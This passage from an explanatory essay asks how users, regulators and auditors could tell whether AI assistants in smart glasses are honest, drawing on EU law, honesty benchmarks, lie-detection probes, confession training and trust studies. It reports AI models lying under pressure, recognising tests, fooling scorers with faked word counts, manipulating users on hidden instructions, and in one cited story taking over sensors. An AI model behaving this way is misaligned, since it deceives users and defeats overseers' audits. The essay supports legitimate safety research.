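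Such a button has advantages over a detector because it takes only a moment to press, raises no false alarms, and leaves the judgement to the user. It is best suited to see-through glasses like Snap's. Even there, a dishonest maker could leave one overlay in place when the wearer pressed the button, but she could find out by lifting the glasses.

On a pass-through headset, a button that claimed to show reality would switch off the overlays but leave the video. Wombacher and colleagues found that software can alter this video without the wearer noticing. The button might therefore do harm by giving people confidence in a false view, and they would do better to take the headset off.

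The button has no useful equivalent for a blind person who relies on spoken descriptions, and the nearest one for a summary is a link to the originals. All of these controls also require the user to think of checking at the right moment. Heise online mentions another option, visible labels of origin, which would appear without the user having to check. But the headset would draw the labels too, so the user would still have to trust it.

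### What European law forbids

If users can't obtain proof, the law could penalize deception. The most direct rule is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques. The ban applies only if the technique is meant to seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or has that effect. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so.

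Under the Act's preamble, significant harm can affect a person's physical or mental health or finances. Hiding a warning about blood thinners should qualify, since the shopper could bleed dangerously after a decision she wouldn't have made with the full label. The chatbots that talked people into sponsored books probably wouldn't, because a disappointing $10 book is hardly a significant harm. It is even harder to show that a slanted news summary qualifies, since it might change how someone sees an issue without leading to a specific harmful decision. The preamble also exempts ordinary advertising that complies with the law, but it names virtual reality as a technology that could make manipulation easier because it allows more control over what people perceive.

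The article covers effects as well as aims, so the word "purposefully" may not excuse a model that accidentally learned to mislead people. In its guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its data or from human feedback without anyone intending it. The guidelines aren't binding, and a court could disagree. If the Commission's reading holds, European law is closer to the functional view of deception than to the intentional one.

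Under the transparency duties in Article 50, providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. They must also mark AI-generated sound, images, video and text in a way that other software can detect. People and companies that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. The same applies to those that publish AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

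None of these duties requires the output to be true. Glasses could comply fully with Article 50 by disclosing that they are AI and marking their speech as synthetic, even if they left out the warning. The duty to mark content exempts ordinary editing that doesn't substantially change the original, and lawyers may well argue about whether that covers brightening a street scene or removing a distracting sign.

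The Article 5 ban has applied since February 2, 2025, and the transparency duties in Article 50 since August 2, 2026. The EU's 2026 amendments mostly postponed separate rules for high-risk systems and kept both dates, but providers whose generative systems were already on the market got until late 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. The code of practice on marking content is voluntary, although Biometric Update describes it as enforceable from August.

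Companies that break the Article 5 ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limits for Article 50 are €15 million or 3%. Fines of that size could make most paid lies unprofitable if regulators caught enough of them, but no regulator appears to have fined anyone for deceptive AI techniques under Article 5.

Authorities have had more success with older consumer law. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission required accessiBe to pay $1 million over false claims that its AI tool could make any website accessible to disabled people. Italy's competition authority investigated DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough that its answers could be false, and closed the case after the company promised better warnings. Both complaints concerned what the company had told people about its product, which is much easier to prove than what information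 a particular shopper got from it at a particular time.

### Could inspectors do for perception what they do for medicine?

The shopper can't verify the painkiller either. She doesn't test the pills and couldn't interpret the trial data. She relies on a regulator that approved the drug, inspectors who visit the factory, laboratories that test samples, and courts that would punish the manufacturer if something went wrong. People trust restaurants for similar reasons. Institutions have made food and medicine far safer than individual vigilance could, and it would be odd to demand that she personally verify her glasses when she has never done this for what she eats or the medicine she takes.

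Outside checks can be useful without providing perfect proof. The possibility of a surprise inspection changes how a factory operates on other days too, and a company that has to keep records finds it harder to cheat without leaving evidence. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year.

However, an inspector can judge a batch of medicine from a sample because the pills are supposed to be identical. An AI system's answers differ from user to user. An auditor with a hundred test accounts sees only the answers those accounts receive, and perhaps none of the accounts resembles that of a lonely 80-year-old who takes blood thinners and has bought everything the assistant ever suggested. If the system misleads only people who are easy to influence, as the models in the study by Williams and colleagues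 did, the auditor's sample may contain no misleading answers.

A system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave differently. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during those tests. The cars passed for years, until independent researchers measured their exhaust on the road. An AI system has many more clues than a car that it is being tested, such as an account with no history or a question no ordinary shopper would ask.

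The Volkswagen case also gives some reason for optimism, because outsiders found the problem once they measured emissions during ordinary driving. The equivalent for AI would be to collect answers from real users who agreed to share them. Signed records would help, since an auditor could compare recordings from thousands of cameras with the assistant's answers and check whether the omissions favoured one seller. However, volunteers may not be typical, and few people would want to hand over everything their glasses recorded in a day, so a regulator would need strict rules about who could see the recordings.

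Auditors can also inspect the company as well as its answers. With legal powers, they could demand its contracts with sponsors, the assistant's instructions and the rewards used in training. This avoids much of the sampling problem, because a company can't easily hide warnings from millions of shoppers, in a way tailored to each one, without some document that describes the scheme. Attestation would let auditors confirm that the instructions they read were the ones in use. Inspecting the company wouldn't help much with a model that had learned to mislead people because human raters approved of its answers, since nobody would have written the deception down.

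## Can tests of the model itself show whether it is honest?

To find deception that a model picked up in training, auditors have to test the model itself.

If a model misreads a medicine label, its report is false but honest. It is dishonest only if it reads a warning correctly and then tells the shopper there isn't one.

Accuracy tests count both honest mistakes and lies as failures, so a model can score better simply by learning more. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but made up facts slightly more often. The company also found a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. To measure honesty, researchers have to compare what a model says with what it has worked out, which they usually learn by asking it.

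### Why asking isn't enough

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe this problem using a model that predicts what cameras will show. Suppose a camera is pointed at a diamond in a vault. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the video would still look fine. A model that predicts the video well probably has information about this tampering, because the tampering determines what the camera shows, but a person watching the video can't see that it happened. The researchers call such information latent knowledge and ask how to train a model to report it.

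People could show the model many videos, ask whether the diamond is still there, and reward answers that match their own. The model could earn that reward by reporting what it has worked out or by predicting what a person watching the screen would believe. Both methods give the same answer when people are right, but only the second earns the reward when a tampered camera fools them. If tampering fools people in ten of 1,000 videos, a model that reports what it knows matches 990 of their answers, while one that predicts their beliefs matches all 1,000.

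Even with perfect judges, an honest model and one that imitates human conclusions would score equally, so training would not favor the honest one. The imitator could pass every test people can mark, then fail the first time a camera trick fools them. Better raters can reduce the reward for plausible inventions, but they can't solve this problem alone. Glasses trained this way might tell the shopper what a person would conclude from a blurry photo of the label, even if the model had read the small print.

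Christiano illustrated where this could lead in a story he published the same year. In it, a society hands more and more work to AI systems and judges them by sensors and audits. When these miss a problem, people add sensors and stricter audits, and train the systems to do well on those too. Eventually the systems take control of the sensors, so everything still looks fine on screen after people have lost control.

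Christiano wrote that this scenario assumed a harder technical problem and had a worse ending than he expected. One reader asked why an AI inspector wouldn't earn a reward by exposing the plan. Christiano replied that people wouldn't recognise the plan as clearly bad even if someone pointed out its problems, and he considered this one of the story's more pessimistic assumptions.

### Detecting faked measurements

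*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault into a short computer program that researchers can test. A "protector" and a "robber" each run some code that may change the vault's contents. Three checks then test for something as shiny as a diamond, something as hard as a diamond, and the word "Diamond" in the vault's printed description. All three are positive in a real success, where the diamond is still there. They are also positive in a fake success, where the robber has replaced the diamond with an equally hard rock and altered code makes the shininess and description checks positive.

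A detector has to tell real successes from fake ones without learning which examples are fake. The researchers gave it 5,000 simple programs where the checks were known to be right and 20,000 harder ones, a tenth of which were fake successes. This imitates a situation where people understand the simple cases but can't label the difficult ones.

Several of the detectors were probes. A probe is a small classifier that looks for a pattern in a model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. The researchers trained one probe on cases where the checks disagreed, because if two checks find a diamond and the third doesn't, something like tampering has probably happened. They then used the probe trained on these failed attempts to look for successful ones.

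Four methods beat the simple baselines on the vault, although the paper's text and summary table are inconsistent about whether they came close to the best achievable result. The second dataset was a set of stories about an AI that has a profit target and may deceive its auditors. The disagreement probe did best there but was far from perfect, and some simpler detectors tended to rate fake successes as more genuine than real ones. No method made much progress on the most realistic dataset, which contained programs that pass their tests but may not work.

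The disagreement probe is trained on clumsy tampering, so it may miss a system that never tampers clumsily. The researchers also created the tampering themselves, so their results show that detection is sometimes possible, but not how well it would work against a model that had learned to tamper in training.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* tested the idea on ordinary questions. The researchers trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, but not otherwise. Probes could usually still find the right answer in the activations, especially in the models' middle layers. This is encouraging because it means researchers can read the right answer from a model's activations even when the model gives a wrong one. But the researchers had installed the fault themselves and knew exactly what triggered it.

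### What models say under pressure

Another approach doesn't require access to a model's activations. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to prompts that give them a reason to lie with their answers to prompts that don't.

Each test concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The researchers first put the model in a situation that pressures it to say something false, such as writing a press statement. They then ask about the same fact neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two related questions. If the neutral answers are consistent, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. A second AI model extracts the claim from each answer, and if the claim made under pressure contradicts the belief, it counts as a lie. This separates lies from errors, because a model that is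 mistaken about the poverty rate gives the same wrong answer with or without pressure.

The original study tested 30 models. The paper lists lie rates for ten of them, ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

The second correlation may partly reflect how the test works. A model's honesty score is the share of tests in which it didn't lie, so evasive answers and cases where it has no consistent belief both count in its favour. The forum post *Smarter models lie less* objects to this scoring. Ren and colleagues found that larger models have consistent beliefs more often, so a lack of consistent belief raises their scores less.

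Scores have risen a lot since then. In October 2026, the top score on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard was 96.28% and the lowest were around 42%. The leaderboard uses 500 unpublished tests so that developers can't train on them. Scale Labs says that evasive answers and missing beliefs make up about 25% to 35% of results. If that range applies to the leading model, it plainly said what it believed in only about 61% to 71% of the tests.

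A model's score also depends on its settings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.27% normally and 82.13% when it reasoned at length before answering. Glasses have to reply quickly, so their maker may well choose the faster setting, and the slower setting's score would then be too high for the glasses.

Honesty also seems to depend on how companies train their models. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of one person's tests of seven newer models, reports that most still fit the old pattern, but two were unusually honest and among the most accurate. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), training the model to be honest made it lie less.

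Companies can also publish a score without treating it as a limit. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI set a maximum dishonesty rate of 50% on MASK, then a week later announced a coding model with a rate of 71.9%. xAI explained that it didn't expect people to use this model widely as a general assistant. SpaceXAI's more recent *Grok 4.6 Model Card* lists a test called "MASK-Rectified", and comparing its scores with those from the original MASK would be unwise.

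Small differences near the top of the leaderboard mean little. People who checked 150 results by hand agreed with the automatic scoring 86.4% of the time. If the scoring is no better on newer models, scoring mistakes could outnumber the lies of a model that scores 96%.

The test counts only explicit falsehoods, which is a more serious gap for anyone buying glasses. A model could leave out every medicine warning without lowering its score.

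### Looking for lies in the activations

MASK would also miss a model that told the same lie under pressure and in reply to neutral questions. A probe could in principle detect the lie, because it uses the model's activations as well as its words.

To build a lie detector, researchers collect a model's activations from honest and dishonest answers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until the total is usually high for dishonest answers and low for honest ones. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on models that had been told to be honest or deceptive, then tested them in situations where a model deceived without such an instruction, for example to conceal insider trading. When set to flag 1% of ordinary chats, their probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers. But if only one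 answer in 1,000 were deceptive, fewer than one in ten flagged answers would be deceptive.

It is harder to know whether a probe has learned to recognise deception or something that happened to accompany it in the training examples. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography. The probe also perfectly separated lies about science and history from honest answers, but the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, so it may have learned to recognise the template.

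Lie-detection probes have done worse on material less like what they were trained on. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that many probes failed on a new kind of honesty test, though a probe trained on all the kinds of material in the study did well on all of them. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who contradict the facts. It reports that probes failed in role-play and that some relied on misleading patterns. It also notes that developers often present a probe as a deception detector when they have trained it to detect lies.

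The shopper's glasses could deceive her by leaving out a fact. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), which studied both invention and omission, cites evidence that different types of deception can look different inside a model, although some overlap heavily. So a probe trained on invented facts might miss a withheld warning. Training the probe on examples of omission should help, but researchers can only include the kinds of deception they have thought of.

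Researchers are also trying to make deception easier to detect. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes a probe used after the model has answered. The researchers ask, "Was your last response deceptive?", fill in "No" on the model's behalf, and read the activations that follow. They do this because a lie may stand out more when the model has to assess what it just said. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tests larger probes, including one that combines activations from several layers over many words, and reports that probes can catch deception the model never puts into words.

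Only someone with access to the model's activations can use a probe. For most commercial glasses, that means the company that runs the model, or an auditor it lets in. The company could use a probe to find deception it didn't intend, but a company paid to hide warnings would have no reason to publish what the probe detected.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report its own misconduct. After the model answers, a system message asks it for a separate report, called a confession. The model has to list the instructions its answer should have followed, judge whether it followed each one, and mention anything it was unsure about. Another model scores the confession for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer. The model can therefore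 cheat on a task, keep the reward for its answer, and get a second reward for admitting that it cheated.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote sentences of the wrong length and put "(12)" or "(18)" after them, which could fool a scoring model that was bad at counting. In its confession, the model wrote that the counts were wrong.

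Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is usually an easier way for the model to earn the confession reward than cheating. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the scorer with a fake solution, so cheating on the problem earns more reward on average. If a false confession also fools the scorer half the time, an honest one earns more on average as long as the scorer accepts it more than half the time. That seems likely, because the model can show how it cheated, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault.

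In an experiment that supported this argument, OpenAI deliberately used a weak scorer for both the model's answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the scorer with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all its failures.

OpenAI's main result is that, averaged across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all answers, not just those involving misconduct. The model would have failed to confess about 9% of its misconduct if it misbehaved in half its answers, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept.

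When the model didn't confess a failure, it was usually because it was confused or hadn't detected its mistake. This is reassuring about its honesty, but it limits how much confessions could help the shopper. If her glasses misread 200 mg as 100 mg, the model wouldn't detect the mistake, so it couldn't confess it. Barak and colleagues also point out that a model may answer honestly when asked about a fault but never reveal one that nobody asks about.

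Confessions are an even poorer defence against a dishonest company. They report whether the model followed its instructions, so a model told to skip a seller's warnings could skip them and truthfully report that it complied. An honest confession could still list the instruction, which would be valuable evidence for an auditor. But the system message requesting the confession would normally come from the company, which could decide not to send it or hide the reply from the shopper.

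### What could a buyer learn from an honesty score?

Suppose a company advertises that the model in its glasses scored 96% for honesty on MASK. This means that the model told an explicit lie in about 4% of written tests that gave it a reason to lie. The score doesn't measure how much of what the glasses say is true, or how well the model reads small print.

The tests most relevant to the buyer are those in which the model's instructions give it facts privately and encourage it to tell the user something else. A company that wanted to hide warnings could give its model similar instructions. Tests of this kind make up 135 of the leaderboard's 500 (27%). A model that scored 96% lied in about 20 tests, and if all 20 were of this kind, it lied in about 15% of that category. The buyer could learn more from the score for this category than from the overall score.

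A low score on an honesty test is more informative than a high one. If a model lied in half of the tests, a buyer has good reason to expect it to deny a warning when instructed to. A high score makes that less likely, but a model that misled people only about one brand of painkiller could still score 100% if none of the tests mentioned that brand. Models also sometimes recognise a test, so a high score may only show how a model behaves when it recognises that it is being tested.

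The score also applies only to the model with the settings and instructions used in the test. The maker of the glasses may use a smaller version or add its own instructions. Attestation could prove which software was running, but it would help the buyer only if someone had tested that same software.

Many buyers won't have a score to interpret. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers of leading models rarely report results from responsible AI tests, and that transparency declined in 2025. Anthropic reports some results closer to what the shopper needs. According to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), the company found that the model left out important information much less often.

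A better test for glasses would use photographs of real medicine boxes. Testers could ask the model to read each label first without commercial instructions, then with the product's instructions, and then with a sponsor's request to play down the risks. If a warning was missing every time, the model probably couldn't read it, but if it disappeared only when the instructions changed, the model had been able to read it.

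## Does people's trust follow what the system deserves?

A good honesty test could show how much trust a pair of AI glasses deserves, but few shoppers will read the results. Most will judge the glasses by their own experience, what the maker says and how professional the product looks.

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), the engineers John Lee and Katrina See argued that designers should aim for appropriate trust rather than as much trust as possible. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe summarise their model in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025). Calibrated trust avoids both overtrust, where people rely on a system more than its abilities justify, and undertrust, where they miss out on help it could have given them.

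Lee and See also cared about how finely trust distinguishes between situations, which they called resolution. A shopper whose trust had good resolution would trust her glasses to read large print in daylight but doubt their reading of small print on a curved bottle.

### How researchers measure calibration

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people to rate it, but people don't always act on their ratings. Researchers learn more by recording how often people accept a system's correct answers and how often they accept its wrong ones. Some also estimate how much trust the system deserves and subtract that estimate from the person's trust. A positive result means overtrust and a negative one means undertrust.

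Averages can hide poorly calibrated trust. Suppose three shoppers each wear glasses that read 100 labels, 80 of them correctly. Each shopper accepts 80 readings and rejects 20.

| How the shopper decides | Correct readings accepted (of 80) | False readings accepted (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Knows when the glasses fail | 80 | 0 |
| Picks readings at random | 64 | 16 |
| Finds the false readings most convincing | 60 | 20 |

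All three shoppers accept 80% of the readings from glasses that are right 80% of the time, so the average gap between trust and trustworthiness is zero. But the first shopper never believes a false reading, and the third believes every false reading.

*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that calculates the gap between the user's trust and its own trustworthiness during a conversation. It scores both, with the trust score running from 0 to 1. About 85% of the trust score depends on whether the user accepts its answers, and the rest on the user's ratings. If the trust score were 0.8, the trustworthiness score 0.5 and the threshold for the gap 0.2, the software would report overtrust, warn the user and prompt the language model to respond differently.

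The researchers logged 144 steps in fifteen sessions about hiring, finance and law. The software's rules called for explanations when users trusted the system too much, but corrections worked better, narrowing the gap between the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness score in all six cases where someone tried them. This is weak evidence because there were only six cases and no comparison group. The gap can also narrow because the score rises while the user's trust stays the same.

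The trustworthiness score is the weakest part of the method. It starts from a general benchmark, and then an observer marks events in the conversation as good or bad and rates how serious they are. If the observer missed a deception, the score would stay high. A user who suspected the deception would then appear to undertrust the chatbot, and the software would presumably try to restore her trust.

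### Trust after a mistake

Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about chatbots' hallucinations, which are false statements that sound plausible. Of the 187 who used chatbots, 49% said these mistakes hadn't changed their trust, 20% said they had lost a little trust and 31% said they had lost a lot.

The researchers conclude that people adjust their trust to the context instead of giving up on chatbots. That is probably true of some participants, but unchanged trust doesn't necessarily match how reliable a chatbot is. Some people may have expected mistakes all along. Others had nothing to react to, since 18% said they had never come across a hallucination and another 14% weren't sure.

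About 11% described trusting chatbots less when more was at stake. One said they trusted the information "100%" when it was "ok to be wrong". This caution is sensible, but it doesn't show that people know when a chatbot is likely to be wrong, since lower stakes don't make a chatbot more accurate.

At least one participant seems to have learned about hallucinations from an example in the survey. That person now felt insecure about "every answer AI has ever given me". Learning that a system can fail may lower someone's trust in all its answers without helping them tell which ones are false. The blind people in the diary study had a related problem. They mostly lowered their ratings after mistakes they happened to discover.

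### Does it help to explain a system's limits?

If people can't learn a system's limits from using it, its maker could explain them in advance. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, with 418 people in the UK and an AI system that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Each person saw 15 cases. For each case, the system scored how likely the mark was to be melanoma and how reliable this prediction was, and showed a map of the parts of the picture that had influenced the prediction. Participants rated their trust and estimated the prediction's accuracy, and the tenth who estimated best earned a bonus.

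Five groups received different introductions to the system. One group saw no example predictions, another saw confident ones, a third saw unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the prediction.

The examples made little difference, whether they were confident or unconfident. Only the warning about small changes had much effect. Compared with seeing no examples, it significantly changed how closely people's trust matched the system's performance on three of six performance measures, and how closely their accuracy estimates matched it on four of six. It had no reliable effect on a general questionnaire about trust in the system. The researchers count this as partial support for explaining limits, which seems fair, though a maker shouldn't expect much from one such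 warning.

Participants saw one of five sets of cases. The set they saw explained about 31% of the variation in how closely their trust matched performance, while the introduction explained about 3%. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed how good the predictions were. But even if everyone had given every case a trust rating of 70, their ratings would have matched performance more closely for some sets than for others. The sets explained only 6.4% of the variation in the ratings themselves.

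The researchers also expected calibration to improve with experience, but found no evidence that it did. They couldn't get a reliable result from the model that would have tested this most directly. Participants never learned the correct diagnoses, so they had little to learn from. Many users of perception tools don't get this feedback either. A shopper, for example, isn't told which of her glasses' readings were false.

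People's average trust was close to the accuracy of the predictions they had seen, but the researchers doubt that this reflects good calibration rather than coincidence. Participants also barely distinguished between trusting a prediction and thinking it accurate (a correlation of 0.87), so these ratings would be a poor way to find out whether people suspect a system's motives.

### Showing people where the AI is unsure

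A tool could instead show a measure of uncertainty with each answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer eight difficult medical questions with help from an AI that got four of them wrong. A quarter of the participants saw the AI's answers with no measure of uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on words where the model's uncertainty was higher. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

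| What people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| A score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shading on each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

People could already tell good answers from bad ones to some extent, since every group agreed with correct answers much more often than with wrong ones. None of the displays measurably improved this ability or made people's final answers more accurate. Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often overall, although a warning should make them agree less.

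A different drawback of the diagram was that people who saw it checked less. They searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people who saw no uncertainty information, and they clicked fewer links. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside help. But the scores came from the same AI as the answer. If a shopper's glasses displayed a reassuring score beside a false reading, she might not ask the pharmacist who could have corrected it.

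The scores may be part of the problem, because language models often give high confidence scores to wrong answers. The researchers kept such scores in to test the methods in current use. Better scores might improve results when the tool makes an honest mistake, but an owner who wanted the tool to lie could also choose the score it shows.

*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Mark Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) compares people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. People overestimated how accurate the answers were when they read the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people's confidence moved closer to the model's and they became better at telling right answers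 from wrong ones.

This result is more encouraging than the medical study's, perhaps because the studies used different measures. Steyvers and colleagues measured what people believed about the model's accuracy, while Villavicencio and colleagues also measured whether people got the right answer. A shopper could become better at judging how accurate her glasses are without becoming much better at choosing pills.

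### Explanations, and thinking first

Explanations give people reasoning they can check, but the evidence that this helps calibrate trust is mixed. Ventura and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people trust a system more without reliably improving their decisions, and Villavicencio and colleagues note that explanations have sometimes made people rely on AI too much. The experiments with false headlines showed that a deceptive explanation can also make a false verdict more convincing.

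Another approach makes people think before they see the AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs on 199 people, including one that had people make their own decision before the AI's suggestion appeared. As a group, the designs reduced people's acceptance of wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did, but didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company competing for users has a reason to leave them out.

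Thinking first also works only if the user has some information to reason from. A sighted shopper could read the front of a painkiller box and guess what warnings to expect before listening to her glasses, but a blind shopper holding an unfamiliar box would have little basis for a guess.

### When a whole crowd trusts the same AI

People also look to each other when deciding what to believe, so one person's miscalibrated trust becomes a problem for others. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, model a social media platform that uses AI to label news stories as real or fake. Readers judge a story one after another. Each has her own impression and sees the AI's label and the earlier readers' verdicts.

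Suppose the first reader trusts the AI more than herself. She repeats its label whatever her own impression is, so the second reader learns nothing new from her verdict. The second reader is then in the same position and also repeats the label. A hundred readers may agree with only one AI label as evidence. If readers trust the AI less than themselves, the early ones report their own impressions, which can correct a wrong label or overturn a right one.

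In the researchers' simulations, overtrusting a weak AI did more harm than undertrusting a strong one. The paper's formulas help explain why and show when the result would reverse. The table gives the chance that a crowd reaches the right verdict, calculated for two kinds of reader, when real and fake stories are equally common.

| Accuracy of the AI | Everyone follows the AI | Readers who are right 70% of the time trust themselves more | Readers who are right 51.5% of the time trust themselves more |
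|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 52% |
| 75% | 75% | 82% | 60% |
| 100% | 100% | 89% | 69% |

Readers who are right 70% of the time lose 25 percentage points by following a useless AI, but only 11 by undertrusting a perfect one. Readers who do little better than guess lose 2 points by following the useless AI and 31 by undertrusting the perfect one.

People can give an AI less weight than its accuracy warrants. Lu and colleagues fitted their model to an earlier experiment with 480 sequences of judgments, each by 11 people. The AI labeled 75% of the stories correctly, while people's own impressions were right only about 51.5% of the time. Anyone who knew these figures should have given the AI's label about 18 times the weight of their own impression, but the average person gave it about half the weight when it appeared after they had formed an impression.

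A minority already gave the AI's label more weight than their own impression, so it would be wrong to conclude from the average that everyone needed to trust the AI more.

These calculations treat the AI's mistakes as random. Suppose instead that someone has made the AI mislabel 80% of the stories about one company. A crowd that follows the AI would then judge only 20% of those stories correctly. If people trusted themselves more, the better readers would judge 67% correctly and the near-guessers 42%. Overtrust would be the worse mistake for both groups, although the AI's overall accuracy might hardly have changed.

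### A tool that is accurate until it matters

Nearly all this research measures trust against the system's error rate. This makes sense when a tool's past mistakes are a fair guide to its future ones. If a shopper's glasses gave 200 readings, all correct, and she treated them as a random sample, she could reasonably estimate a chance of about 0.5% that the next would be false. That estimate would be meaningless if the glasses gave deliberately false readings only about a seller she had never bought from.

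A deceiver may even be accurate to earn trust. In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), the economist Joel Sobel analysed a listener who doesn't know whether her adviser is a friend or an enemy. An enemy has a reason to tell her the truth about small matters, so that she will rely on the adviser for larger ones. The enemy lies once a single lie would gain more than keeping her trust.

Suppose the maker of the glasses expects to earn $40 from a customer over the next two years, and would lose her if she caught it lying. If she were sure to catch every lie, the maker would earn more by being honest about any product where a lie earned less than $40. She would see that the glasses were honest about shampoo and biscuits, but this would be no evidence of whether they would be honest about a $5,000 medical device, where a lie could earn more than $40. The better she learned from experience, the more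 she would trust the glasses when she came to buy the device.

None of the experiments described above tested whether an adviser could earn people's trust and then exploit it. A good test would give one group an adviser that was right about fifty small questions before lying about one that could lose them a lot of money. A second group would hear the same lie from an adviser they had never used. If the first group lost more money, their good experience would have made them easier to deceive.

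Lee and See's theory can account for this problem. In their theory, trust in a system can depend on its performance, how it works, and its purpose, which includes the intentions of the people who built or supplied it (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025, *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*). Experience mostly teaches people about performance, but when a tool deceives them, they have usually misjudged its purpose.

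People seem to judge purpose, but they may use superficial clues. Hannig and colleagues surveyed 526 students and staff at a German university that offers its own chatbot. The chatbot uses an outside provider's language model in an interface with the university's logo and colours. The 116 people who regularly used both this chatbot and ChatGPT trusted the university's more, considered it more private and noticed fewer hallucinations in its answers.

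The researchers suggest that the university's branding was one reason, but they didn't test this, and the chatbots also differed in other ways. For example, ChatGPT showed a warning about mistakes below the text box, while the university's chatbot showed one only on the login page. Trusting a university's motives more than a company's may well be reasonable, since the university has less to sell. But a logo doesn't make a language model more accurate, and a dishonest company could put a respected institution's logo on its product.

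### Exposing manipulation as it happens

An interface could also warn people about a chatbot's purpose while they talk to it. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested such an interface in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. They had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on a topic such as overwork or trusting companies with personal data. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to push each person towards a harmful belief about the topic, using tactics such as flattery, false urgency and appeals to authority.

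Each person sent between seven and ten messages. For 250 people, the chat looked normal. The other 238 used an interface called DISARM, which interrupted them after the chatbot's third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag marked each manipulative reply. People could open a tagged reply to see the manipulative wording highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and its possible hidden aim. A summary counted the tactics used so far.

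Before and after the chat, people rated how true the harmful belief was on a scale from 0 to 100. They moved an average of 15.30 points towards the belief without the interface and 3.30 points with it, a 78% reduction. This reduction didn't measurably depend on the topic. The interface had no effect on people's confidence in their beliefs, which rose by about 11 points in both groups.

People who saw the disclosures also thought less of the chatbot. The table shows some of their ratings, which they gave on a scale from 1 to 7 before the researchers revealed the deception.

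| Rating | Normal chat | With DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| It was ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 |
| It was capable | 5.09 | 4.09 |
| Its advice was biased | 4.30 | 5.55 |
| I plan to act on some of its advice | 4.24 | 3.23 |

The interface protected people even though most of them didn't confront the chatbot. They showed no resistance in 40.5% of their messages, argued with the content of its advice in 28.4%, and challenged its motives in only 4.6%. People who resisted less tended to move further towards the harmful belief, but this may be because they found it more convincing to begin with.

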